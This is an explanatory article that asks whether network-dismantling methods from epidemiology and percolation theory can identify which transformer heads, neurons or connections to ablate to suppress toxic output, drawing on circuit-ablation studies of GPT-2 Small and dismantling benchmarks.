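# Can network dismantling theory tell us where to cut to block unwanted model behaviors?

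## What does it mean to cut a behavior out of a transformer?

Network dismantling is the study of which nodes to remove from a network so that it splits into disconnected pieces. For example, when vaccine is limited, it does the most good in the people whose immunity breaks the chains of infection. An engineer who wants to stop a language model from producing toxic text, but can disable only ten of its parts, has to make a similar choice about which ten to disable.

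There are too many combinations of parts to test them all. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 156 parts even on a coarse count, and there are more than a quadrillion ways to pick ten of them. Picking at random does little, so the choice matters. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and random attention heads (the parts that carry information from one word to another) in Mistral-7B, which has about a thousand of them. The chosen heads were those whose output lined up best with a list of toxic words, and the experiment flipped the sign of that output. Flipping 16 chosen heads cut toxic replies to about two thirds of their original number on two test sets, while flipping 16 random heads left the number at 95 to 100 percent. Flipping 32 chosen heads cut it to 66 percent on one test set and 49 percent on the other, while flipping 32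 random heads raised it to 113 percent on the first. Flipping the sign does more than disable a head, because it turns a push toward toxic words into a push away from them.

### Components and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token enters as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in this model, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only through it. For one token position and one layer with twelve attention heads,

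*x*′ = *x* + (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₂) + *m*

where *x* is the stream that enters the layer, each *h* is the output of one attention head, *m* is the output of the layer's MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and *x*′ is the stream that leaves. Apply the formula twelve times and the final stream turns out to be a plain sum: the original token vector, plus everything that every head and every MLP layer added on the way.

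An attention head moves information between positions. It reads the stream at earlier tokens, computes a weight for each, and writes a result into the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output independently. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 Small MLP layer computes one number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Here, "component" means any removable part, whether an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

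After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if we hold fixed a rescaling step that comes just before the unembedding. This lets us calculate how much each part of the model contributed to a logit. For example, one head might add 3 to the logit of an insult, while one neuron might subtract 1.

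Disabling a component removes its own contribution and also changes those of later components, which take its output as input. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the largest contributors to a prediction in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, and the logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions. The remaining components changed their output and made up the rest, an effect known as self-repair, so finding out what a removal does requires carrying it out.

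### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behavior. In the classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name "John". The circuit consists of attention heads in seven categories. The paper tests whether it performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), includes every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and includes no others (minimality). The circuit did well but failed the hardest test. Completeness matters most for someone who wants to block a behavior, because a component missing from the circuit may be able to keep the behavior going.

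Ablation means replacing a component's output, or a single connection, with some other value to see what changes. Node ablation changes what every later component receives, while edge ablation changes what only one of them receives. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) apply edge ablation to GPT-2 Small by writing it as a graph of 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each node reads a sum of the outputs of the nodes before it, which gives 11,611 connections. To cut the connection from one head to a later one, they replace the earlier head's term only in the sum that the later head reads. This allows more precise cuts, because a head may serve several unrelated functions and cutting one of its connections can leave its other functions intact.

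### What to put in a component's place

Something has to stand where the old output stood, and a transformer has no natural "off" value. Researchers mostly use four replacements:

- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component gave on another input.
- Optimal ablation writes whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance on the task.

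In resample ablation, the experimenter can pick the other input at random or choose it to isolate one fact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with values taken from "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so any change in the answer comes from the landmark.

An invented example shows why the replacement matters. Across five prompts, head A adds 4, 4, 4, 5 and 8 to the logit of a certain insult, and head B adds −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3. A head's importance here is the average size of the change in that logit when the engineer ablates the head.

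| Replacement | Importance of head A | Importance of head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean (5 for A, 0 for B) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Resample (average over all draws) | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| Optimal (4 for A, 0 for B) | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Zero ablation makes A look twice as important as B, but every other method puts B ahead by a factor of two or more. They disagree because A adds roughly the same amount whatever the prompt, while B's output depends heavily on it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. Both rankings are valid, but for different aims. A's steady contribution is worth removing to stop the model from writing the insult, while B is the better candidate for the head whose output distinguishes between prompts.

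In a real model, later components may also respond badly to a value that never occurred in training. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* therefore separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried, and spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value itself disrupts later components. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by using the constant with the lowest expected loss. A randomly drawn replacement can't do better on average, because its expected loss is an average over constants. On the Mary and John task, for the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling, and 11.1 percent of that under zero ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the use of zeros as the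 replacement, not from the loss of the component's information.

Oskin found that the choice of replacement mattered much less in one setting. When the largest contributors to a prediction were removed, the share of cases in which the predicted token changed differed by at most seven percentage points between zero, mean and resample ablation. The two results are compatible because a large contribution is lost whatever replaces it, while the replacement for a middling component can easily contribute more than the component did. An engineer who can remove ten components will probably be confident about the first few and much less confident about the rest.

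Optimal ablation is also poorly suited to blocking a behavior, because it uses the constant that best preserves performance on the chosen task. If the task is producing toxic text, that constant preserves the most toxicity. It is still useful as a test, because a cut that works even with that constant has removed something the behavior needs.

### When a cut succeeds

A cut must stop the unwanted behavior and preserve the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues call these requirements efficacy and specificity, and their experiment shows how easy it is to meet one without the other. They searched for a small set of connections in GPT-2 Small whose ablation would make the model bad at predicting toxic posts from the forum 4chan but leave it good at predicting ordinary web text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for the same purpose. In the table, toxicity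 is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1, for the model's replies to toxic prompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Toxicity of replies | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Fine-tuned against toxic text only | 0.015 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Fine-tuned against toxic text and for ordinary text | 0.009 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
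| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to their mean | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

Fine-tuning all but ended the toxicity. Done crudely, it also wrecked the model's grasp of ordinary text; done with more care, it left a model that copes with ordinary text until a toxic passage comes before it. The cuts have the opposite fault. They cost almost nothing elsewhere, but 72 percent of the average toxicity survives the smaller cut and 62 percent the larger. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies the cuts did better, bringing the score from 0.944 down to 0.567 and 0.441. (The two cuts came from searches with slightly different settings, so the gap between them can't settle whether zero or mean ablation is the better tool.)

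The requirement to spare other abilities is easy to neglect because a drop in the target behavior looks like success on its own. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. They compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated that task's own circuit and when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the method used to find the circuits. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The circuits of heads and MLP layers had passed the usual check, since removing them hurt accuracy on most of the tasks more than removing random components of the same number and kind, but they mattered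 to each task mostly because they mattered to the other tasks as well.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of components is necessary for a behavior if removing the set stops the behavior. It is sufficient if it can produce the behavior with everything else ablated. A component can meet one condition without meeting the other, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two heads, A and B, that feed a third component, C. If C needs both heads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If C needs only one of them, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In the second case, an engineer who removed one head at a time would wrongly conclude that A and B have nothing to do with the behavior, even though removing both would stop it.

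The two counts also differ for real predictions. Oskin divided the model into 46,080 units, each a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and examined individual next-token predictions. At the median, 53 units carried 90 percent of the predicted token's logit. Removing units in order, starting with the largest contributor, changed the prediction after 13 removals. Only 8 units were enough to produce the predicted token when Oskin set every other unit at that position to zero. When two searches with different starting points both found a sufficient set for the same prediction, the sets had no units in common about a fifth of the time. Destroying one sufficient set may therefore fail to block the prediction if another remains intact.

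Some researchers look for components that pass both tests. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each attention head by the estimated probability that toxicity would appear with a given feature of the head's output and disappear without it. Steering the selected heads away from toxic output, instead of disabling them, reduced toxicity by up to 5.34 percent more than competing methods did. The estimate comes from observed activity and relies on assumptions about what the heads have in common, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

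Li and colleagues illustrate the distinction by picturing the transformer with its input at the bottom and its output at the top. Most circuit research looks for a sufficient set, which contains a vertical path through the circuit. Stopping a behavior requires a horizontal cut, which is a set of nodes or connections whose removal blocks every path from a source to a target.

### The analogy with epidemics

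Network science has long studied how to block paths. A network consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a contact network, the nodes are people, and an edge joins two people who might infect each other. A connected piece is a group of nodes all linked to one another by paths of edges, so a disease that enters it can in principle reach everyone in it. Vaccinating a person amounts to deleting a node. Deleting the right nodes breaks the giant component, the connected piece that holds a sizable share of the population, into fragments too small to sustain an epidemic. *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem as finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal brings the largest connected piece below a chosen size. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) points out that,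 when the problem is applied to immunization, the solution may determine who gets protection first.

Network dismantling and the engineer's problem both involve finding a small set of parts whose removal stops something from spreading, whether a virus through a population or information from a toxic prompt to the next token. Hu and colleagues recount that networks in which a few hubs hold a large share of the connections withstand random losses, but a handful of targeted removals can break them apart. If a transformer had similar weak points, an engineer might find them from a map of its connections and skip most of the trial ablations.

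## How does network science choose which nodes to remove?

Any rule for choosing nodes has to do better than removing them at random. As nodes are removed at random, the giant component shrinks gradually until, at a fraction of removals called the percolation threshold, it disappears and only small pieces remain. A good rule reaches that point with far fewer removals. Judging rules this way assumes that a network must be connected on a large scale to function, as Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*.

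### The percolation threshold

The degree of a node is its number of connections. Write ⟨k⟩ for the average degree in a network and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of the squared degrees. Someone who follows a random edge to one of its ends is more likely to arrive at a well-connected node than at a poorly connected one, because a node with ten edges sits at the end of ten of them. The average degree at the end of a random edge is therefore higher than ⟨k⟩ whenever degrees vary. It is

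κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

One of those κ edges led to the node, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If that number is above one, each step reaches more nodes than the last, and the paths spread through a large part of the network. If it is below one, they die out. So a giant component exists when κ is greater than 2. Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this condition in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), independently of Molloy and Reed, who had reached it earlier by another route.

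Now remove a random fraction *f* of the nodes. Only a share 1 − *f* of the onward edges still leads anywhere, and the paths stop spreading when (κ − 1)(1 − *f*) falls to one. The threshold is therefore

critical *f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

The argument assumes that nodes with given degrees connect at random and that loops are rare, so a path seldom returns to the same node.

In a purely random network, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, κ equals ⟨k⟩ + 1, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, the form given in *Network resilience* (2020). With four connections per node on average, the network breaks apart once 75 percent of its nodes have been removed at random. Uneven degrees raise the threshold. In a large network where 90 percent of the nodes have 2 connections and 10 percent are hubs with 22, the average degree is still 4, but ⟨k²⟩ is 52 and κ is 13, so the network holds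 together until 92 percent of its nodes have been removed at random.

The Internet is an extreme case, with the share of nodes that have degree k falling roughly as k^−2.5. For any exponent between −2 and −3, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing with the size of the network while ⟨k⟩ does not. Cohen and colleagues calculated that more than 99 percent of the Internet's nodes would have to fail at random before the giant component collapsed. That figure depends on the size of the largest hubs. *Network robustness and fragility* uses the same exponent but makes degrees far above 100 rare, and finds that the network survives the loss of just over 80 percent of its nodes.

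### Removing the hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) measured how much easier hubs make it to break a network deliberately. It compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. One was purely random. The other was scale-free, meaning its degrees followed a power law like the Internet's, with many poorly connected nodes and a few very large hubs. The researchers removed nodes either at random or in order of degree, starting with the highest, and tracked the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, randomly removing 5 percent of the nodes left that length unchanged, while removing the 5 percent with the highest degree doubled it. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing the top 2.5 percent more than tripled it.

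The giant component followed the same pattern. Under attack, it vanished once the scale-free model had lost about 18 percent of its nodes, the web sample 6.7 percent and the Internet map 3 percent.

For the random network, Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of about 28 percent under both attack and random failure, and concluded that targeting makes little difference when all nodes have similar degrees. The random-failure figure conflicts with the formula above, which gives 75 percent for a random network with this average degree. If the formula is right, choosing nodes by degree helps even in networks without real hubs, though less than in networks with them.

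For the invented network with 10 percent hubs, the same reasoning, counting only onward edges that pass through surviving nodes, shows that the paths stop spreading once 95 percent of the hubs are removed. Those hubs are 9.5 percent of all nodes, whereas random removal has to take out 92 percent. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* worked out the corresponding theory for scale-free networks and found that removing a small fraction of hubs is enough. A published reply, *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, redid the calculation with whole-number degrees instead of a continuous approximation and concluded that the original had seriously overestimated how much damage such networks can take.

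### Betweenness, fixed and recalculated

Targeting nodes by degree can miss the one whose removal would best break up the network. Suppose two cliques of five nodes (groups in which every node connects to every other) are joined through one extra node, the bridge, which has a single edge to each clique. The bridge has degree 2, its two neighbors have degree 5, and the other eight nodes have degree 4. Degree targeting removes one of the bridge's neighbors first, which splits the network into pieces of 6 and 4 nodes. Removing the bridge would instead leave two pieces of 5, the most even split that one removal can achieve.

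Betweenness measures how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node. When a pair of nodes has several equally short paths, each counts as a fraction:

betweenness of *v* = sum over pairs (*w*, *w*′) of [shortest paths from *w* to *w*′ through *v*] / [all shortest paths from *w* to *w*′]

Every path between the cliques crosses the bridge, so its betweenness is 5 × 5 = 25. Each gateway lies between the four other members of its clique and the six nodes outside the clique, so its betweenness is 4 × 6 = 24. The remaining nodes score 0. *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (Holme, Kim and colleagues, 2002) counts each pair in both directions, which doubles the scores to 50 and 48 but doesn't change the ranking. Betweenness correctly picks the bridge here, by a narrow margin.

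Once the bridge is removed, the gateways' betweenness drops from 24 to 0 because no path has to pass through them. A fixed ranking, computed once at the start, still lists them next, although removing them only trims the cliques from five nodes to four. A recalculated ranking reflects the drop. Holme and colleagues compared fixed and recalculated versions of both degree and betweenness on six networks (a collaboration network of physicists, a network of Internet traffic and four computer-generated models). Recalculating usually did more damage, except on a "small-world" network, a ring of nodes with local connections and a few random shortcuts. After about a quarter of that network's nodes were removed, recalculated degree did the least damage of the four rules, probably because nearly all the nodes have similar degrees.

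Recalculation matters more for betweenness than for degree. In the scale-free model, recalculated betweenness did the most damage over a long series of removals, followed by recalculated degree, fixed degree and fixed betweenness. Removing a node changes only its neighbors' degrees but can reroute paths anywhere in the network, so a betweenness ranking goes out of date faster. Keeping that ranking current is slow, because scoring every node once takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges, and recalculation repeats that work after each removal.

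Whether degree or betweenness works better depends on the network. Removing nodes by betweenness did more damage to the physicists' network, removing them by degree did more to the purely random one, and the two were about equally effective on the Internet data. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, nevertheless counts betweenness among the most effective guides for vaccination and adds that strategies generally improve with more knowledge of the whole network.

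### Acquaintance immunization

Health authorities rarely have that knowledge. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a way to find hubs without mapping the network. Health workers pick a person at random, ask for the name of a random acquaintance, and vaccinate the acquaintance instead.

It works for the same reason that a random edge tends to lead to a well-connected node. Someone with 50 acquaintances can be reached through any of 50 people, compared with only 2 for someone with 2 acquaintances. In a network of *N* nodes connected without regard to degree, each draw picks a given node of degree k with probability k/(*N*⟨k⟩). A random walk from neighbor to neighbor also visits nodes in proportion to their degree, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* notes that vaccinating along such a walk is equally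 effective.

How many people need the vaccine? Let *p* be the number of draws divided by the number of nodes, and let P(k) be the share of nodes with degree k. A node with degree k fails to name one particular neighbor in all the draws with probability e^(−*p*/k). Write ν for the average of this probability over the nodes at the ends of random edges. The epidemic stops at the value of *p* for which

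Σ [k P(k)/⟨k⟩] × (k − 1) × ν^(k−2) × e^(−2*p*/k) = 1

where the sum runs over all degrees. The term in brackets is the chance that an edge leads to a node of degree k, and k − 1 is the number of edges leading onward from it. The last two factors together keep track of immunity along the path: ν^(k−2) is the chance that none of the node's other neighbors has named it, and e^(−2*p*/k) is the chance that it has not named the nodes just before and after it. As with random removal, the epidemic dies out when each step leads on to fewer than one new node. The vaccinated share of the population is then 1 − Σ P(k) ν^k.

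For the invented network with 10 percent hubs, the solution is *p* ≈ 0.57. At that point the procedure has vaccinated 95 percent of the hubs and 24 percent of the other nodes, or 31 percent of the population. This is a third of what random vaccination needs, but more than three times what would be needed with a full list of the hubs. Results on real data are similar. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham calculated that the method lowers the threshold for scale-free networks from nearly 100 percent to about 25 percent. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) puts the threshold at 20 to 25 percent, which is better than random choice but worse than targeting. It proposes a different method that also uses only local information but nearly matches the best targeting.

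Acquaintance immunization favors nodes with many connections, so it fails when the crucial node has few. In the network of two cliques, the best target is the bridge. The method selects it only by first drawing one of the two gateways, with probability 2/11, and then choosing the bridge from that gateway's five neighbors, with probability 1/5. The bridge is therefore selected with probability 2/55, or 3.6 percent, compared with 1/11, or 9.1 percent, when picking a node at random. Each gateway is selected with probability 3/22, or 13.6 percent.

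### Collective influence

Degree, betweenness and acquaintance immunization all judge nodes one at a time, but the aim is to find the best set. No known method does that efficiently for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *Network dismantling*, prove the difficulty by connecting the task to a famous hard problem. If the remaining pieces may contain only one node each, the removed set has to touch every edge, and finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-complete. Larger permitted pieces do not make it fundamentally easier, unless they can be nearly as large as the network itself. (Removing edges instead of nodes, they remark, is a much easier problem.)

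Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for a good approximation. They adapted percolation theory's test of whether paths keep multiplying in a typical random network to one particular network. They used the network's non-backtracking matrix, which has a row and a column for each direction of each edge. An entry is 1 if one directed edge leads straight into another without turning back, and 0 otherwise. Powers of the matrix count walks of increasing length that never double back, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which the number of these walks grows with each extra step. For a random network, the corresponding factor was κ − 1. Removing a node sets the entries for its edges to zero, so the task is to bring λ down to 1 with as few removals as possible.

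Minimizing λ exactly is again too hard, so Morone and Makse derived a score that approximates how much each node contributes to the growth. The collective influence of node *i* is

CI(*i*) = (kᵢ − 1) Σ (kⱼ − 1)

where the sum runs over all nodes *j* at a distance of exactly ℓ steps from *i*, and ℓ is a radius that the user chooses. The first factor counts the ways onward from the node itself, and the sum counts the ways onward from the nodes ℓ steps away. At ℓ = 0 the ranking is the same as ranking by degree. The procedure is to remove the node with the highest score, lower its neighbors' degrees by one, recompute the scores and repeat until the giant component is gone.

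The network of two cliques shows how much depends on the radius:

| Node | Degree | CI at ℓ = 1 | CI at ℓ = 2 | CI at ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Gateway | 5 | 52 | 16 | 48 |
| Other clique member | 4 | 39 | 3 | 12 |

At ℓ = 1 the bridge ranks last, because its score depends only on its two edges and the two gateways. At ℓ = 2 the score includes eight clique members, and the bridge ranks first. At ℓ = 3 no nodes are that far from the bridge, so its score is zero and a gateway ranks first again. Morone and Makse show that larger radii give better approximations in large networks, where loops are rare, but in a small network with many loops, finding the right radius is partly luck.

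On a network of Twitter users, Morone and Makse's method with ℓ = 5 eliminated the giant component with fewer removals than several standard rankings. After the same number of removals, the other rankings still left a giant component containing 30 to 70 percent of the network, and they needed about 50 percent more removals to eliminate it. Morone and Makse attributed part of the difference to clustered hubs, because removing several hubs that mostly connect to one another wastes removals. They also noted that degree rankings miss "weak nodes", which have few connections themselves but sit among hubs.

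### Breaking the cycles first

A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a network without cycles is a forest, or collection of trees. Braunstein and colleagues cite a proof that removing at most one node in every *C* + 1 is enough to cut a forest into pieces of at most *C* nodes. For pieces of up to 1,000 nodes, that is less than 0.1 percent of the forest's nodes. In random networks without very large hubs, almost all the removals needed for dismantling therefore go toward breaking the cycles.

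The Min-Sum algorithm first looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every cycle. A candidate set breaks all the cycles if, once it is removed, repeatedly stripping away nodes with at most one remaining neighbor leaves nothing. Each node thus gets a removal time, which is zero if it belongs to the set and otherwise one step after all but one of its neighbors have gone. These times let the algorithm check for cycles across the whole network using a rule that involves only neighbors. The algorithm passes messages along the edges. For every possible removal time, a message gives the smallest number of nodes that the set must include from one side of the network. The algorithm updates the messages until they settle, then selects each node for which a removal time of zero gives the smallest set. Finally, it cuts the remaining trees and puts back every removed node that can return without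 making a piece too large.

The two cliques show why putting nodes back matters. Suppose no piece may have more than five nodes. Breaking all the cycles in a clique of five takes three removals, so the two cliques take six. If these spare the gateways, they leave a chain of five nodes with the bridge in the middle, and removing the bridge brings the total to seven. The clique members then return one at a time, each time choosing the one that would end up in the smallest piece, until both cliques are whole. The bridge stays out because returning it would join them, so only one of the seven removals remains. The result depends on which nodes are removed first. If the first step had removed the gateways, both would have stayed out and the bridge would have stayed in place, which is one removal more than necessary.

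Braunstein and colleagues tested Min-Sum on a purely random network with 78,125 nodes and an average degree of 3.5. By the formula above, random removal would need to take 71 percent of the nodes. Min-Sum broke the network into pieces of at most 1,000 nodes by removing 17.8 percent, close to the estimated theoretical minimum of 17.5 percent. Collective influence needed 20.6 percent. The relative difference was larger on a Twitter network with 532,000 nodes, where Min-Sum needed 3.4 percent and collective influence needed 5.6 percent.

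Much of Min-Sum's advantage on the Twitter network came from putting some removed nodes back, a step that can follow any method. According to Braunstein and colleagues, this step reduced the number of removals by 20 percent for Min-Sum and by 32 percent for collective influence. With it, collective influence would need to remove about 3.8 percent of the nodes, which closes most of the gap.

They also tested whether a node's value depends on the rest of the set. Running Min-Sum 1,000 times on the random network, with small random differences to break ties, produced 1,000 sets of nearly equal size, and any two shared 82 percent of their nodes on average. If some nodes were valuable on their own, the ones that appeared most often should have made an even better set. But removing nodes in order of how often they appeared required removing 20.1 percent of the network, compared with 17.8 percent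 for any of the original sets. A node's usefulness therefore depended on which others were removed with it.

The same experiments cast doubt on the special role of weak nodes. In a random network with an average degree of 6, Braunstein and colleagues barred Min-Sum from removing any node with fewer than five connections, and the set that broke all the cycles grew by only 0.2 percent. Other nodes could replace the low-degree ones, although low-degree nodes did appear in the best sets. But no other node can replace the bridge between the two cliques if the aim is to split the network evenly with one removal. Weak nodes probably matter most in networks with bottlenecks, and random networks have few bottlenecks.

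Breaking all of a network's cycles also requires a minimum number of removals. The forest that remains always has fewer edges than nodes, so a densely connected network must lose many edges, and each removal destroys only as many as the node has. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* gives a lower bound. In a network with *n* nodes, *m* edges and a highest degree of Δ, any set that breaks all the cycles has more than (*m* − *n*)/(Δ − 1) nodes. The paper finds such methods competitive only on sparse networks. It also tests the steps of one such method separately. Breaking the cycles accounted for 86 to 90 percent of the removals, and the benefit came from the order in which the method dealt with the cycles. Choosing which node to remove from each cycle by collective influence was no better than choosing by degree on one family of networks, and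 worse on another.

### Which methods lead now

*NETBREAKER* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison, testing 30 methods on 185 networks that range from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. It counts how many nodes each method had to remove before the largest piece held no more than 10 percent of the original network. It also plots the size of the largest piece as nodes are removed and measures the area under the curve. A small area means that the network breaks up early, which matters for a vaccination campaign that may run out of doses halfway.

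| Method | Median share of nodes removed | Median area under the curve | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 0.397 | 100% |
| Degree, fixed | 20.0% | 0.108 | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated | 16.1% | 0.089 | 100% |
| Betweenness, fixed | 23.4% | 0.121 | 87.0% |
| Betweenness, recalculated | 10.3% | 0.054 | 67.0% |
| Collective influence | 13.7% | 0.079 | 95.1% |
| Min-Sum | 10.9% | 0.083 | 96.8% |
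| BPD | 10.7% | 0.077 | 98.4% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 0.082 | 100% |
| Explosive Immunization | 11.9% | 0.065 | 99.5% |
| FINDER (learned) | 15.3% | 0.092 | 100% |
| MIND (learned) | 14.7% | 0.086 | 85.4% |

BPD, CoreHD and Min-Sum had the best average ranks on the number of removals, and all three break cycles first. BPD (belief-propagation-guided decimation) uses message passing to estimate how likely each node is to belong to the smallest cycle-breaking set. CoreHD is much simpler and repeatedly strips away the nodes on dangling branches, then removes the highest-degree node from what is left. Both typically finish in under two seconds. Explosive Immunization ranked best on the area under the curve. It works backward from an empty network, adding nodes in an order that delays the giant component for as long as possible.

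Recalculated betweenness looks even better by median, but each median covers only the networks on which the method finished. Recalculated betweenness finished on none with more than 100,000 nodes, and Yang and colleagues penalized such failures in their rankings. It remains a strong choice for small networks, where the extra computing time hardly matters. In the benchmark, betweenness did worse than degree when both were fixed but better when both were recalculated, which is consistent with what Holme and colleagues found about the value of recalculation.

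Collective influence ranked second on the area under the curve, better than it did on the total number of removals. It shrinks a network steadily, whereas methods that break cycles first can leave a large piece intact until late. The largest drop from a single removal was typically 18 percent of the network for Min-Sum and 5 percent for collective influence. If only a fraction of the removals needed to dismantle a network can be made, the method that needs the fewest in total may therefore be the wrong one to use.

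Some recent papers make stronger claims for their own methods. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) reports that its method, MIND, which learns by trial and error on artificial networks, beats eight rivals on most of the networks tested. *Latent Geometry Driven Network Automata for Complex Network Dismantling* (Adler, Grassia and colleagues, 2026) reports that its family of methods outperforms all others, and that the simplest version, which uses only the number of neighbors two connected nodes share, works best. In the benchmark, that version removed a median of 16.8 percent of the nodes and completed 79 percent of the networks. CoreHD did much better on both measures. Yang and colleagues conclude that learned methods do not yet consistently beat the older ones.

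The papers may disagree partly because they compare different versions of the same method. On one metabolic network in the review by Artime and colleagues, Min-Sum's area is 34 percent larger than the best method's if removed nodes stay out, and 6 percent larger if they can be put back. The published comparison for MIND includes Min-Sum, but the scores match the version that doesn't put nodes back.

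The type of network matters at least as much. Artime and colleagues found that collective influence had the smallest area on 19 of 25 social networks. On the road network of Colorado, its area was 15 times that of Explosive Immunization. Nearly all road junctions have three or four connections, so a score based on degrees barely distinguishes them, while the best cuts follow large-scale features such as rivers and mountain passes. Artime and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm suits every network. Their review also covers a method for networks where some nodes are harder to remove than others.

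Studies also differ on when a network counts as broken. Some have stopped removing nodes when the largest connected piece shrank to 1, 10 or 18 percent of the original network, and others stopped as early as 80 percent. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* that we can't say how robust a system is without specifying the model of the system, the property that should survive, the set of disturbances and the way of measuring the effect. Different choices have led to opposite conclusions. One study found that food webs withstand the loss of species better when they have more connections, while another found the reverse for networks of species that benefit one another, such as plants and their pollinators.

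Yang and colleagues tested only undirected, unweighted networks, and excluded any whose meaning depends on edge direction or weight. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, and some connections carry far more of it than others.

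## What do these rules say about a transformer's wiring diagram?

Li and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small is regular enough that every rule can be worked out by hand. Its 158 nodes are the input, the output, 12 MLP layers and 144 attention heads, 12 per layer. Each node has an edge to every later node, except that heads in the same layer have no edges between them. An MLP layer counts as later than the heads in its own layer.

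- All pairs of nodes: 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403
- Pairs of heads in the same layer: 12 × (12 × 11 / 2) = 792
- Edges: 12,403 − 792 = 11,611

About 94 percent of the possible edges exist. A random network of the same size with four connections per node would have 316.

### Every rule on one graph

Each head has 146 connections because it connects to every node except the other 11 heads in its layer. The remaining 14 nodes have 157 connections each. These two counts, and the fact that no two nodes are more than two steps apart, determine all the scores.

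| Score | Each head | Each MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 146 | 157 |
| Betweenness, following the arrows | 0 | 0 |
| Betweenness, ignoring the arrows | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Chance of selection in one acquaintance draw | 0.63% | 0.68% |
| Collective influence, ℓ = 1 | 3,091,980 | 3,573,648 |
| Collective influence, ℓ = 2 | 231,275 | 0 |
| Collective influence, ℓ = 3 | 0 | 0 |

Betweenness is zero for every node if paths have to follow the direction of computation, because whenever one node can reach another, a direct edge joins them and the shortest path passes through no other node. Ignoring direction produces small positive scores, but these come entirely from the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer. Each pair is joined by 146 two-step paths, and the scores are meaningless because every one of those paths runs against the direction of computation on one of its two edges, so no information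 can travel along it.

Acquaintance immunization relies on the neighbors of a random node being better connected than the node itself. Here the average degree is 146.97 and the average degree at the end of a random edge is 147.04, so choosing a random node's neighbor has almost no advantage over choosing the node itself.

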